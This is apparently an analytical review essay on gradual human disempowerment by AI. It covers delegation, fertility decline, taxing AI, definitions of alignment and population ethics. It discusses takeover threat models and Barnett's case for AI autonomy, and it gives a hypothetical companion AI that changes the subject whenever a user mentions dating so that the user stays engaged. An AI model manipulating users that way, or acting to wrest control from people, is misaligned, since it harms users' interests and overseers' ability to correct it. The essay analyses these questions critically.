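Keeping a person formally in charge might not help much either. thezvi asks what good human oversight is if the overseers know that they can't judge the decisions and will probably lose their jobs if they slow things down. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that each time an institution bypasses human judgement, it gets worse at exercising that judgement, until people still have the vote but nobody has the expertise to challenge a decision. Sienicki and Sienicki add that each step could be reasonable on its own. A hospital, a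 court and a tax office might each be right to delegate, but together they could still leave people with nowhere to appeal.

### Does the story leave out the opposition?

*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that this literature includes only the feedback that makes things worse and leaves out resistance. People who feel threatened by a technology organise, strike and sometimes riot. The paper expects AI to divide societies between people whose livelihoods depend on it and people who want to stop it. It also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and China's government controls companies more tightly. Its term "social singularity" means the point at which the expectation of very powerful AI changes how people develop or govern AI, possibly before such AI exists.

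A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose that each unit of influence people lose leads, through other institutions, to *r* further units. If *r* is below 1, then

total loss = first loss ÷ (1 − r)

When *r* is 0.5, the first loss eventually doubles, and when *r* is 0.9, it grows tenfold. At 1 or above, the loss never stops growing. If *r* is 1.1 but people win back 0.3 units for every unit they lose, the net figure is 0.8, and the loss stops at five times its original size. Resistance can therefore limit the loss even if it is weaker than the forces it opposes, as long as it brings the net figure below 1. Nobody has measured either *r* or how much people win back.

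The objection is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they suggest taxes, oversight rules and better democratic processes. But they treat resistance mainly as something that competition weakens, and they don't estimate how strong it might be.

The critique's historical evidence is weaker than its logic. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers wrecked threshing machines in the 1830s. Neither group stopped the machines, and even according to the critique, such revolts often had little lasting effect. British wages barely rose between 1790 and 1830 while output per worker grew quickly, according to *Position*, a paper on taxing AI (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026).

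The Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 did better and won limits on how studios could use AI. They had leverage because the studios still needed their scripts. People who expect to become replaceable therefore have the best chance of resisting before it happens. The idea of a social singularity is most useful here because it concerns what people do in advance. But the critique doesn't show that they would succeed. It accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, and that disempowerment might proceed gradually for a long time before unrest interrupted it. The critique gives reason to think a smooth worldwide decline is less likely, but it reveals much less about the eventual outcome.

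### The votes of November 2026

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share wanted the government to protect workers.

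Voters have also acted, siding against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 people, voters removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported a $1 billion Meta data centre. The next governor of Texas campaigned on a moratorium, and the governor she defeated had already told regulators in September to stop issuing permits. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that citizens rather than officials initiated more than half of the measures. Groups linked to the AI industry spent millions of dollars on the elections but achieved little, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

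This is good evidence that people will not just do nothing. It is weaker evidence that they will keep their influence, because many of these voters were worried about electricity bills, water and pollution. A town that refuses a data centre can still use AI that runs in another state, and none of the measures stops an employer in Piqua from replacing its accountants with AI.

The votes could still slow automation by making computing scarcer. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of the capacity planned in the United States. Suppose the whole world lost 45% of its computing and nobody replaced it. If computing kept growing 2.6-fold a year, as it did recently, it would reach any given level about seven months late. If it grew 30% a year, the delay would be a little over two years. These delays are upper limits, since companies can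 build elsewhere and existing data centres would keep running.

Correction is harder in national politics. President Trump has opposed slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage, so countries face the same problem as the two firms. Voters who want a slowdown may also struggle to find politicians who will deliver it, since Americans in the same poll had little confidence in either party to manage AI, according to the Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

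### Paying people to have children

Governments have tried to raise birth rates for decades, and their record shows how well they can correct a slow decline when they want to. Cash payments raise births, but only slightly. The review of child benefits mentioned earlier found that payments worth 10% of a household's income raised births by 0.5–4.1%. The United States would need about 34% more births to get from 1.57 children per woman to 2.1. If the effect scaled proportionally, that would take benefits worth around 80% of household income on the most favourable estimate and nearly seven times that income on the least favourable.

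Childcare may work better. When West Germany expanded public nurseries, economists who compared counties estimated that ten more places for every hundred children under three raised births by about 3%. If that held elsewhere and for much larger expansions, fifty more places per hundred children would raise a fertility rate of 1.57 to about 1.8, a considerable increase but not enough to stop the population from shrinking.

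Some of these extra births may just be children whom parents would otherwise have had later. Although many governments have tried to help parents, the lifetime averages described above show little sign of recovery.

Very large payments might do more, and a government with a big income from AI could afford them. But governments want more births largely because they need future workers and taxpayers to support the old, and the machines that provided the money would also remove that reason. Voters might still want help raising children for their own sake, but whether they got it would depend on how much the government still listened to them.

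### Taxing AI before it's too late

Irwin and colleagues propose that governments tax the use of AI while they still have a reason to look after their citizens. Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, and companies usually charge by the token. Under a 10% token tax, an AI company that billed a customer $1 would owe 10 cents to the government of the customer's country, so countries without data centres would also get a share.

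*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) gives some support to taxing AI based on where people use it. In its simulations, a robot tax misses most of the lasting profit from automation because AI companies can book it in whichever country they choose, while a levy on AI services reaches that profit wherever the servers are.

Collecting the tax would be difficult. Companies could under-report tokens, so Irwin and colleagues want cloud providers to check the counts. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount for each type of model, much as Norway does with oil, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model itself. They acknowledge that the first two methods don't work yet, and that a firm running an open model on its own computers could avoid the tax. The United States might also retaliate, as it threatened to do when European countries taxed its internet companies.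 Irwin and colleagues suggest that a group of countries could resist this better than one alone.

Another weakness is that the tax would apply only to AI that consumers buy, and AI that businesses use would be exempt to avoid discouraging investment. A company that replaced its accountants with an AI system would pay nothing, so the tax would do little to protect their jobs or to change the choice facing the two parcel companies.

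An early law to collect money from AI companies would protect people mainly if it also settled who receives the revenue, for example through an equal payment to everyone that a later government couldn't cut without a referendum. A government that no longer needed its citizens would still want the money, but it would have less reason to spend it on them.

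## Is it an alignment failure if nobody is coerced and every AI does as asked?

An AI system can do exactly what its owner asks while other people lose their jobs, their wealth or the chance to have children. Whether that is an alignment failure depends on what should be aligned and with whom.

The narrowest standard is intent alignment. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, a 2018 forum post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, counts an AI as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. The definition covers motives but not results, so an AI that buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them is aligned even if the operator prefers oranges. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano spoke instead of an AI trying to do what "we" want. This change in wording makes no difference for a personal assistant, but it matters a great deal for a product that a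 company runs for millions of users, because the company and the users may want different things.

A more demanding standard is that AI should serve a person's considered interests, meaning what they would want if they were well informed and had time to think. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics for a cold because the patient insists is trying to do what the patient wants, but isn't serving the patient's considered interests. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) similarly argues that AI should respond to human needs and not merely be safe or compliant.

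Kulveit and colleagues use a broader concept, societal alignment, which they define as the degree to which a system satisfies what people want, individually or collectively. They apply it to economies, states and cultures as well as to AI. They don't claim that an aligned society is also ethical or just.

| Case | Does the AI try to do what its operator wants? | Does it serve its user's considered interests? | Does society produce what people want? |
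|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, informed people choose few children | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| People want children but have lost the income to raise them | Yes | Yes, but the user is their former employer | No |
| A companion app designed to hold attention keeps users from forming couples | Yes, if the operator is the company | No, if the user wants a partner | No, if many users want one |
| Human wealth falls to 1% of the total while living standards rise | Yes | Yes | Depends on whether people want a say over the rest |
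| Competing firms delegate decisions and nobody can reverse it | Yes | Yes, given what rivals do | No |

Intent alignment never fails here because the cases assume that every AI does as asked.

### The five cases

Suppose a couple with plenty of money and free time has one child because they would rather travel and see their friends. Their AI assistant books the flights. If millions of couples do the same, the population shrinks, but that doesn't show that anyone got something they didn't want.

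Suppose an AI accounting system has replaced both of them at work, and nobody compensates them. They would like a second child but can't afford one. The system does the accounts correctly and never deceives the employer who runs it, so making it more obedient or more honest wouldn't help them. The failure lies in how the economy distributes income. The failure would be the same if a much simpler program had taken their jobs, which is a reason not to blame it on the AI's alignment.

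The companion app is harder to judge. The company wants users to spend as many hours as possible on the app, so the companion tries to keep them talking. It may also be doing just what a lonely user asks for on a particular evening. If each evening out gave him a 1% chance of meeting a future partner, staying in tonight would make little difference, but staying in two evenings a week for three years would mean missing a 96% chance (1 − 0.99^312). A companion that served his considered interests would encourage him to go to the party he mentioned. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) makes the general point that a model can behave as intended and still do harm as part of an exploitative business model.

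Other people are worse off too if many users stay at home, because anyone who does go out meets fewer people. Still, no published study has shown that AI companions reduce births. The app also doesn't fail a user who has thought it over and prefers a chatbot.

Kulveit and colleagues would see a fall in humanity's share of wealth to 1% as an enormous loss of human potential, even if living standards held up, because people could no longer direct most resources towards ends they choose. But that judgement doesn't follow from their own definition of alignment. If people want good food, health and company, and get them, society satisfies what they want whoever owns the other 99%, unless they also want a say over it. A tiny share of wealth is better evidence that societal alignment has become fragile than that it has failed, since people with so little would struggle to do anything if the arrangement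 stopped suiting them.

In the last case, the owners of the two parcel companies both ended up worse off after handing over to AI. Each AI system did what its owner wanted, and each owner chose sensibly given what the other did. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes this as a failure of alignment to "compose", because AI systems that are aligned individually can still form a harmful collective. A very good adviser might have noticed the trap and proposed a binding agreement between the companies, although competition law could forbid it.

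Customers may well get their parcels sooner. If they gain more than the owners lose, people overall may be getting more of what they want from society than before. The case fails the societal standard mainly because nobody can reverse the arrangement, even if it later starts to harm people.

### How far do people choose small families?

The first two cases differ in whether people have the number of children they want. Both kinds of couple exist, and surveys give some idea of how common each is.

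Pew Research Center's *U.S. adults in their 20s and 30s plan to have fewer children* counts planned children as those people already have plus those they still intend to have. In 2002, American women aged 20 to 24 planned 2.4 children on average. Ten years later, women of the same generation planned 2.5. By 2023, when they were 40 to 44, they had 1.9. If they had carried out their plans, their fertility would have been comfortably above the replacement rate.

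Younger women plan smaller families from the start. Between 2012 and 2023, women aged 20 to 24 went from planning 2.3 children on average to planning 1.5, and the share who had or planned to have any fell from 93% to 66%. If they fell short of their plans by the same proportion as the older group, they would have about 1.2 children each (1.5 × 1.9 ÷ 2.4), 0.9 below replacement. Lower plans would account for 0.6 of that gap, or two-thirds. On these figures, low fertility in the United States is becoming more of a choice, though some of these women will change their minds.

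*What's Behind Declining Birth Rates in the US?* (Bradley, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, partly supports this. It compared generations of women at the same age and found that the desire to have children had dropped dramatically, but only in Generation Z, the youngest group. It also found that having children had become medically more difficult for every generation since the baby boomers. Nobody chooses that difficulty, and later motherhood alone doesn't explain it, because the women compared were the same age.

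This finding and Pew's figures both come from the National Survey of Family Growth, so neither independently confirms the other. They differ in that Pew found that plans had also fallen among women aged 30 to 34, from 2.5 to 1.9 children, and most of these women are too old to belong to Generation Z. One explanation is that many of them still want children but no longer intend to have them. PRB describes research by Luca Badolato that identifies such a group in the same survey. Planned family size therefore already reflects some of the obstacles people expect, so it would be a mistake to treat every low plan as a free choice.

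International evidence also suggests that people's ideal family size has changed less than their plans to have children. *Falling Fertility* (Fernández, Berniell and Onofri, 2026) reports that the average ideal number of children fell by 5% between 2012 and 2022, from 2.42 to 2.31. Over a similar period, the share of people who intended to have a child within three years fell by a quarter, from 28% to 21%. The gap is especially wide in South Korea, where seven in ten adults consider two or more children ideal, but the average number they expect to have is 1.07 (Lee, 2026, *The gap between ideal and reality in the number of children*).

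The reasons people give for having few or no children depend heavily on who is asked. Cohen (2026), in *Most Americans who aren’t having children don’t want to*, reanalysed a survey of childless adults and found that most of their reasons were personal preferences, such as not liking children or wanting other things more. For *Young adults want relationships, children and hopeful futures* (2026), UNFPA, the UN's population agency, surveyed 108,926 internet users aged 18 to 39, most of whom wanted children. Among them, 72% rated money and housing as an important barrier. A quarter of those over 24 who wanted to marry or live with a partner were single and not dating. The sample doesn't represent any country's population, and people who rate money as an important barrier may still have several children.

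Unmet desire doesn't explain the whole gap between ideal and actual family size. Catherine Pakaluk, who wrote a book about women with large families, warned in an interview carried by Angelus News that people state their ideals before they have to weigh a child against everything else in their lives. Her caution is fair, but it applies less well to women who still planned 2.5 children in their early thirties and knew fairly well what having a child would require of them. In KFF's *What Would Make Women More Likely to Have Children?*, four in ten women said they would be more willing to consider having a child if they could get paid leave or support with the cost of childcare. For a large minority, then, the choice depends on circumstances that a government could change.

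### When does a choice count as consent?

People can only consent to what they roughly understand. Women who postpone having children may not know how much harder it will become to conceive. If so, those who reach their forties with fewer children than they wanted do so partly because they were badly informed. Better information can't solve the whole problem, because nobody knows what raising a child will cost in 2045 or whether there will be jobs for that child.

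A choice might also be less free if AI shaped the wishes behind it, although influence alone can't invalidate a choice, since culture shapes what everyone wants. Kulveit and colleagues note that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. Fernández and colleagues trace much of the fall in wanted births to such ideals. More people now think children interfere with their parents' freedom, and fewer think a fulfilled life requires them. Most of this change came before chatbots were widely used, so AI companions can't have caused it, but the algorithms that select social media posts may have contributed.

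A better test is whether people would stand by a wish after learning how they came to have it. A woman who decides against motherhood after long talks with her sisters would probably stand by her decision. A man who wants to stay single might not if he learned that his AI companion changed the subject whenever he mentioned dating, because the company that made it earned more while he was single.

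The societal standard, which is based on satisfying people's wishes, also has a loophole because those wishes can be shaped. If people want two children and have one, society can close the gap by making children affordable or by persuading people to want only one. American women aged 20 to 24 now plan 1.5 children, and the country's total fertility rate is 1.57. Judged by those two numbers, American society gives young women the families they want, even though the birth rate didn't rise to meet their wishes. The standard needs some independent check on where the wishes came from.

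How long people have to change their minds also matters, because the harder a choice is to undo, the less their early agreement should count as permanent consent. Voters can remove a government after a few years, but a woman who decides at 45 that she wants children will usually be too late, and a company that dismissed its last experienced planner ten years ago may be unable to take back the planning.

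Finally, people can consent to their own decisions without consenting to the combined result. In a 2024 Pew survey, 47% of American adults thought the country would be worse off if more people decided against having children, and 20% thought it would be better off. Yet hardly anyone has a baby for the country's sake. The young adults in UNFPA's survey ranked the future workforce among their least important reasons for wanting children. One couple's extra child has no noticeable effect on a nation of 340 million. Millions of couples can therefore choose freely and still produce an age structure that many of them consider harmful, which gives them a reason to vote for policies that help parents.

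### Is "misalignment" the wrong word?

There is a good case for keeping all this out of the definition of AI alignment. Christiano accepts that a broader definition would be defensible, but he prefers the narrow one because the broader one includes problems that he considers much less urgent and that probably need completely different techniques. He would accept a term other than "alignment" for the problem of what an AI is trying to do, as long as the problem has a name.

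The broad definition also covers problems that town councils dealt with long before AI, such as housing. A housing shortage that stops couples from having children counts as societal misalignment because it fails to give people what they want. The term "misalignment", borrowed from engineering, also suggests that there is a correct setting for experts to find, whereas citizens disagree about what they want and settle their disagreements by voting. *Relative Principals* concludes that aligning AI with human values first requires deciding which humans, which values and which processes. Those are political questions, and Ball (2026) treats them that way in *Introducing Intelligence Age* when he asks how a free society should be restructured to preserve individual rights and agency.

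This objection is right about small families. Calling a low birth rate "misaligned" implies that women are having the wrong number of children, and a government that believed this might start to pressure them. The objection is weaker for irreversible delegation, because voters can settle a question only while they can still change what governments and companies do. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose that ability, and leaving the matter to politics doesn't ensure that they keep it.

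Much of the disagreement disappears if people say what is aligned with whom. Saying that the accounting system serves the employer but the economy no longer serves the couple is more informative than calling the whole situation aligned or misaligned.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about how much authority people should hand over to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will, and in many cases should, pass authority to superintelligent systems. She also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but that people should stay in charge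 in many other cases, even if they make worse decisions.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI work at Meta, rejected any "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. Dean Ball, who also works at OpenAI, told Axios that it is extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, though not all of them welcome it.

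Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He opposes letting AI govern, but thinks it is often desirable for AI to drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software by itself. He accuses his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*). But *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) pointed out that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

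Both sides were arguing mostly about a deliberate handover, but the parcel companies never decide on one. Setting prices and choosing suppliers are tasks, and an owner can automate them all without letting AI govern anybody. Amodei's distinction works well for a single car or drug, but a country could follow it in every case and still come to depend on systems that nobody can replace. Wang's and Altman's statements have the same weakness, because a company can oppose a handover while selling the software that brings it about one task at a time. Amodei came closer to the gradual problem when he added that it may make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI to limit the disruption to jobs.

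### Who would have to act?

Calling an outcome an alignment failure affects whom people hold responsible for it. A developer has to fix an AI system that deceives its operator, but if an AI companion keeps people lonely, the responsibility lies with the company that chose to maximise their hours of use. A regulator could require that company to report how many users who say they want a partner later find one. *Pluralism in AI Governance* describes a similar idea called "institutional safety", under which regulators would assess the organisation that deploys a model as well as the model itself.

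The couple who lost their income need a government that taxes and redistributes, and an AI developer may have nothing to fix. Responsibility is spread most widely when competing firms delegate to AI, because a firm that holds back alone loses business. Responsibility then falls to whoever can bind all the competitors at once, which in a worldwide market means several governments acting together.

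Different labels also lead to different research. Work on intent alignment examines what models are trying to do, and researchers can at least test whether a model lies to its operator. Kulveit and colleagues want a field of "ecosystem alignment", which would draw on economics and ecology to study how to preserve human values and agency in systems of people and AI. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) likewise proposes aligning AI and institutions together. This broader research has no agreed test yet, and it needs people who understand taxes, courts and elections as well as people who train models.

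If funders apply the term "alignment" to every harm from AI, research on deceptive models may have to compete with research on income support for the same grants. But a definition limited to intent would let a company truthfully announce that it had solved alignment even if the workers its product replaced could no longer afford children. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* warns against treating alignment as a complete technical solution to the risks AI poses to society, and that warning holds under either definition.

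## Is a smaller and less influential humanity a loss if people live well?

Whether people consented to losing numbers and influence doesn't settle whether the result is bad, because people can agree to things that harm them and benefit from things they never chose.

Barnett (2025), in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, argues that humanity's loss of influence needn't be bad if it is peaceful. In the peaceful loss he describes, humanity's share of wealth, prestige and decision-making falls to a very low level, but AIs don't kill people, steal their property or take away their rights, either during the change or afterwards.

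He begins with the landed aristocrats who lost their dominance during the Industrial Revolution. Most of the new wealth didn't come at their expense. Aristocrats who invested in industry often grew richer, and many who didn't still lived as well as before. People outside the aristocracy gained a great deal, and few people now wish the aristocrats had kept their position.

Barnett then argues that AIs could have as good a claim to influence as the people who displaced the aristocrats. Parents let their children grow up, become powerful and pursue their own goals. He reasons that if the kind of mind a child has justifies this freedom, an AI with a similar mind deserves it too, whatever it is made of. He finds AI alignment uncomfortably similar to an imagined case in which people are genetically engineered only to serve their parents, and their owners rewrite their wishes if they want anything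 else, even something as harmless as collecting paperclips.

Finally, he expects freedom to make peace more likely. AIs have a reason to rebel if people treat them as slaves, but being able to own property and trade gives them a lawful way to pursue their goals. He accepts that society should extend these freedoms cautiously, because nobody has much experience with such minds.

Barnett is right that a falling share of wealth or power isn't harmful in itself. But he counts a loss of influence as peaceful only if AIs also behave well afterwards, so his conclusion is nearly true by definition. People who give up influence in 2040 can't check how AIs will treat their grandchildren in 2100, so they need to know how likely it is that a transition that starts peacefully will stay peaceful.

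### How far the comparisons hold

Factory owners needed the same food, air and medicine as the dukes they displaced, so a country that suited the owners could hardly become unliveable for the dukes. A duke's children could also marry into industrial families or work in their firms. AIs need chips and electricity instead, and they might thrive on a planet too hot for farming. Barnett suggests that people could join the AIs by uploading their minds to computers, but nobody knows whether that is possible.

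Commenters under Beren's post disagree about how well the aristocrats did. One notes that the heirs of European nobles are still rich, and another replies that this counts only the families that survived and leaves out the French royals and the Qing dynasty. Neither traces what happened to a whole aristocracy. Barnett's comparison fits Britain much better than countries where revolutionaries took the nobles' land.

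Lukas Finnveden, replying to Barnett, points out that ordinary people gained on the aristocrats by earning wages. AIs might not be able to gain on humans this way, because anyone could copy them until their pay covered only their running costs. Barnett thinks AIs might earn more than that at first, and sees nothing inherently wrong with subsistence wages. If Finnveden is right, humans might keep their wealth for longer. But any wealth they lost might go to companies that endlessly reinvest their profits, in which case nobody would gain as ordinary people did when the aristocrats declined.

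The comparison with children also depends on whether AIs are conscious and how they get their preferences. Barnett thinks advanced AIs will probably be conscious, because consciousness seems widespread among animals and so presumably does something useful. He also leans towards the view that a being's preferences matter even if it doesn't feel pleasure and pain as people do. Another commenter, Guillaume Corlouer, objects that a very capable AI might have no experiences at all, and that nobody can tell without a working theory of consciousness. A third points out that AIs get their preferences from training, so a developer could ask its model to sign its new rights back to the company. Parents also influence their children, but they can't retrain them or make copies of the most obedient one.

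Duvenaud asked Barnett whether he was proposing "complete, advance capitulation to whoever takes over". He argued that if people learn to value whoever ends up in charge, they will approve of the takeover, but they could make themselves approve of anything that way. This is a little unfair, since Barnett wants to respect AIs for their minds and not for winning. Duvenaud's other question, whether AIs will decide that people matter morally even if people decide that AIs do, is harder to answer.

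### Ten billion people or two

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Suppose welfare is scored from 0, a life barely worth living, to 10, an excellent one. One world contains ten billion people at welfare 5, and another contains two billion at welfare 9. The table applies three of the approaches in the survey article *Population Ethics* to these worlds.

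| View | Ten billion at 5 | Two billion at 9 | Better world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total: add up everyone's welfare | 50 billion | 18 billion | Larger |
| Average: welfare per person | 5 | 9 | Smaller |
| Critical level: add up only welfare above 3 | 20 billion | 12 billion | Larger |
| Critical level: add up only welfare above 5 | 0 | 8 billion | Smaller |

The critical-level view favours the smaller world if the threshold is above 4. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. If the two billion people in the smaller world would also exist in the larger one, the smaller world is better for each of them, and it doesn't harm the other eight billion because they never exist. If the two worlds contain entirely different people, neither world is worse for anyone.

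All of these views have awkward consequences. On the total view, a trillion people at welfare 0.06 would be better than either world, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. On the average view, the birth of someone with welfare 8 makes the smaller world worse, even if she loves her life and harms nobody. On a person-affecting view, it is hard to condemn a policy that leaves later generations miserable if it also changes which people are born, since the people who suffer under it would otherwise not have existed.

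Variable-value theories are designed to avoid such results by behaving like the total view in small populations and like the average view in large ones. Spears and Stefánsson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, found that two leading versions become nearly the same as the total view under plausible assumptions about how many people will ever live. A simplified version shows why. Suppose a world's value is its average welfare multiplied by a number that grows with population, but more and more slowly. If adding a person with a tenth of the average welfare doesn't make the world worse, then 1% more people at the same average must make it at least 0.9% better, compared with 1% better on the total view.

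The welfare of conscious AIs would also count toward the total. If the two billion people shared their world with ten billion AIs at welfare 5, total welfare would be 68 billion, more than in the world of ten billion people. If the AIs felt nothing, and only experience mattered, the total would be 18 billion. Anyone who regrets small families because of the good lives that are never lived therefore has a similar reason to want happy AIs. On a person-affecting view, not creating the children or the AIs harms nobody.

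The example favors the smaller world by assuming that people there live much better. Low birth rates alone probably wouldn't cause that. If machines made everyone rich, ten billion people might also reach welfare 9, unless land or energy ran short. The two worlds would then be equally good on the average view, and the larger one would be much better on the total view.

### Is there a right number of children?

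Weil argues that a fertility rate of 2.1 is neither natural nor best. American women born in 1960 had two children on average, but only 35% had exactly two. He compares populations whose birth rates have stayed the same long enough for the mix of ages to settle. One that shrinks by 2% a year, roughly the result of one child per woman, can consume 7.5% less per person than one of constant size. The gap is 14.5% if children need less than working-age adults and old people need more. Depending on these needs, consumption per person is highest when the population shrinks by about 0.25% a year or grows by slightly less than 1%.

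The transition to a smaller population is harder than living with one. Weil calculates that South Korea's number of workers relative to what everyone needs will fall by 27.5% to 32.5% between 2020 and 2050. Part of that fall is the end of a temporary high, when the country had few children and not yet many pensioners. For the United States, Weil (2026), in *How Much Would Continued Low Fertility Affect the US Standard of Living?*, expects low fertility to have a small negative effect, and only after a long time. Returning to replacement fertility would lower living standards for several decades, since children cost money long before they start work.

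In the interview *Making the Case for People* (Oppenheimer, 2025), the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso say they want the world's population to stabilise eventually. They don't call for huge families or think stability requires women to give up progress towards equality. One of their reasons is the link between population and new ideas, which Jones models. Spears doubts that the world would know as much today if its population had stayed at one billion, its level in 1800. They also think good lives are good in themselves. They add that a smaller population wouldn't solve climate change, because emissions have to fall in the coming decades, while the population is still growing.

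Weil has a good reply to the argument about knowledge, at least for the next few decades. Education is a much cheaper way to get more scientists than higher birth rates. AI that does research would weaken the argument further.

These economists reach such different conclusions largely because they value good lives differently. A population that shrinks by 2% a year for a century ends at 13% of its original size, and each person consumes 7.5% to 14.5% less than in a steady population. This is a manageable problem for someone who cares about average wellbeing, but on the total view about seven-eighths of the good lives are missing. Weil accepts that the total view would favour populations several times larger than most rich countries have now, and fertility well above replacement.

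In the long run, stability matters more than size. A population that starts at ten billion and shrinks by 1% a year forever will live a total of one trillion person-years (10 billion ÷ 0.01). A steady population of two billion reaches the same total in 500 years and then keeps adding to it. Someone who takes the total view could therefore accept a much smaller humanity, as long as it stopped shrinking.

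But decline doesn't have to continue forever. Karpf, in *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, objects that having few babies now doesn't stop later generations from choosing larger families, and that Spears and Geruso dismiss this possibility. Lifetime birth rates that fell low have not rebounded so far, which supports Spears and Geruso. Still, Karpf is right that later generations could choose larger families, provided they have the means to raise children and a say in how their society works.

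### Fewer people, or less control

Having fewer people and losing control are separate losses, though a very small population might find control harder to keep. If two billion people run their own affairs, they miss the company and ideas of the people who might have existed, but they can decide to grow again. A population of ten billion that AIs look after well still has that company and those ideas, but it can't change how anyone treats it.

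Control may not matter apart from its results. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) thinks the best future is one in which AIs make most high-stakes decisions, once people have tested them thoroughly and know they are aligned. The blogger suggests that voting may be valuable only because it leads to good decisions. Nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer should vote on which treatments to develop, and citizens already leave most decisions to elected representatives. But citizens can remove those representatives, which is a large part of why it is safe to trust them.

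Bales notes that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from people losing democratic control. Human control isn't valuable just because the controller is human. Most people alive today have almost no influence over the course of civilisation. They have much more influence over where they live, whom they marry and how they spend their free time, and they could keep that influence in a world that AIs govern.

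Even so, many people would probably give up some comfort to govern themselves. The residents of a town might prefer a slightly ugly park that they argued over for two years to a better one that a machine designed overnight. But few would accept a famine to keep that control. If control has value in itself, people can still reasonably trade it for other things, but the trade is much riskier if they can never reverse it.

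### Would the good life last?

As long as everyone's life keeps improving, a decline in humanity's share of wealth harms people mainly indirectly, by making land harder to afford and property harder to defend.

Suppose welfare is 9 in a society run by AIs and 7 in one where people govern themselves. Each year, either society has a 1% chance of a disaster that reduces welfare to 0. People who govern themselves take ten years on average to fix the problem, but people without control never can. Over a century, average welfare is then about 6.4 for the people who govern themselves and 5.7 for the others. If the yearly risk is 0.5%, the averages are 6.7 and 7.1, so handing over control is better. It could also be better if the AIs were wise enough to avoid or repair disasters. The answer depends on how often disasters happen and who can fix them, and nobody can estimate either for a society that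 AIs run.

People don't need to be powerful to be safe, which is one reason for optimism. Each person is far weaker than the rest of humanity combined, yet most people feel safe because the law protects them. AIs might uphold human property rights out of self-interest, since an AI that helped seize people's land would show other AIs that their property wasn't safe either. But societies have often protected the property of some people while denying rights to others, and AIs could similarly protect each other's property while denying rights to humans.

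Duvenaud imagines monkeys living in a valuable forest next to a human city. Some monkeys have human representatives who faithfully argue for their interests. Other humans and organisations care only about their own growth, and get richer faster because they don't spend time helping monkeys. Without anyone needing to hate monkeys or break the law, governments tax the forest and companies bid for it until even the monkeys who own index funds have to sell their land and then go broke paying rent.

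thezvi thinks humans probably wouldn't survive for long once AIs controlled the future and a growing share of its resources. That may be too pessimistic, because a tiny part of a vast economy could feed everyone. But humanity would lose a safeguard. As Bales points out, people who care whether humanity continues to exist now make many of the important decisions.

Bentham's Bulldog proposes a compromise in which people keep full control of the solar system and AIs decide what happens in the rest of the universe. The AIs would be giving up a tiny share of everything they could reach, so AIs that cared about people even slightly would have little reason to break the agreement. AIs that didn't care at all would have a reason to break it, because the solar system would be their nearest supply of energy and metal.

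## Which indicators would reveal the decline early, and what do they show now?

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Consumer spending went up, and corporate profits rose by $206 billion. Hourly pay rose 0.7% from a year earlier, after inflation. Yet workers received 52.7% of what businesses produced, the smallest share since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

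These figures are compatible because output per hour grew by 2.4%, more than three times as fast as pay. If both kept growing at those rates for 50 years, and consumer prices rose in line with the prices of what firms sell, the labour share would fall to about 23%, even though average pay would rise every year and an hour of work would buy 42% more than it does today.

Kulveit and colleagues expect this sort of prosperity to hide a loss of economic influence. Output includes building a data centre that serves only other machines, just as it includes building a hospital. Consumption can also hold up for a long time if people live on dividends and transfers. Population size would reveal the decline even later, because most people who will be alive in 2050 have already been born.

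### What to measure instead

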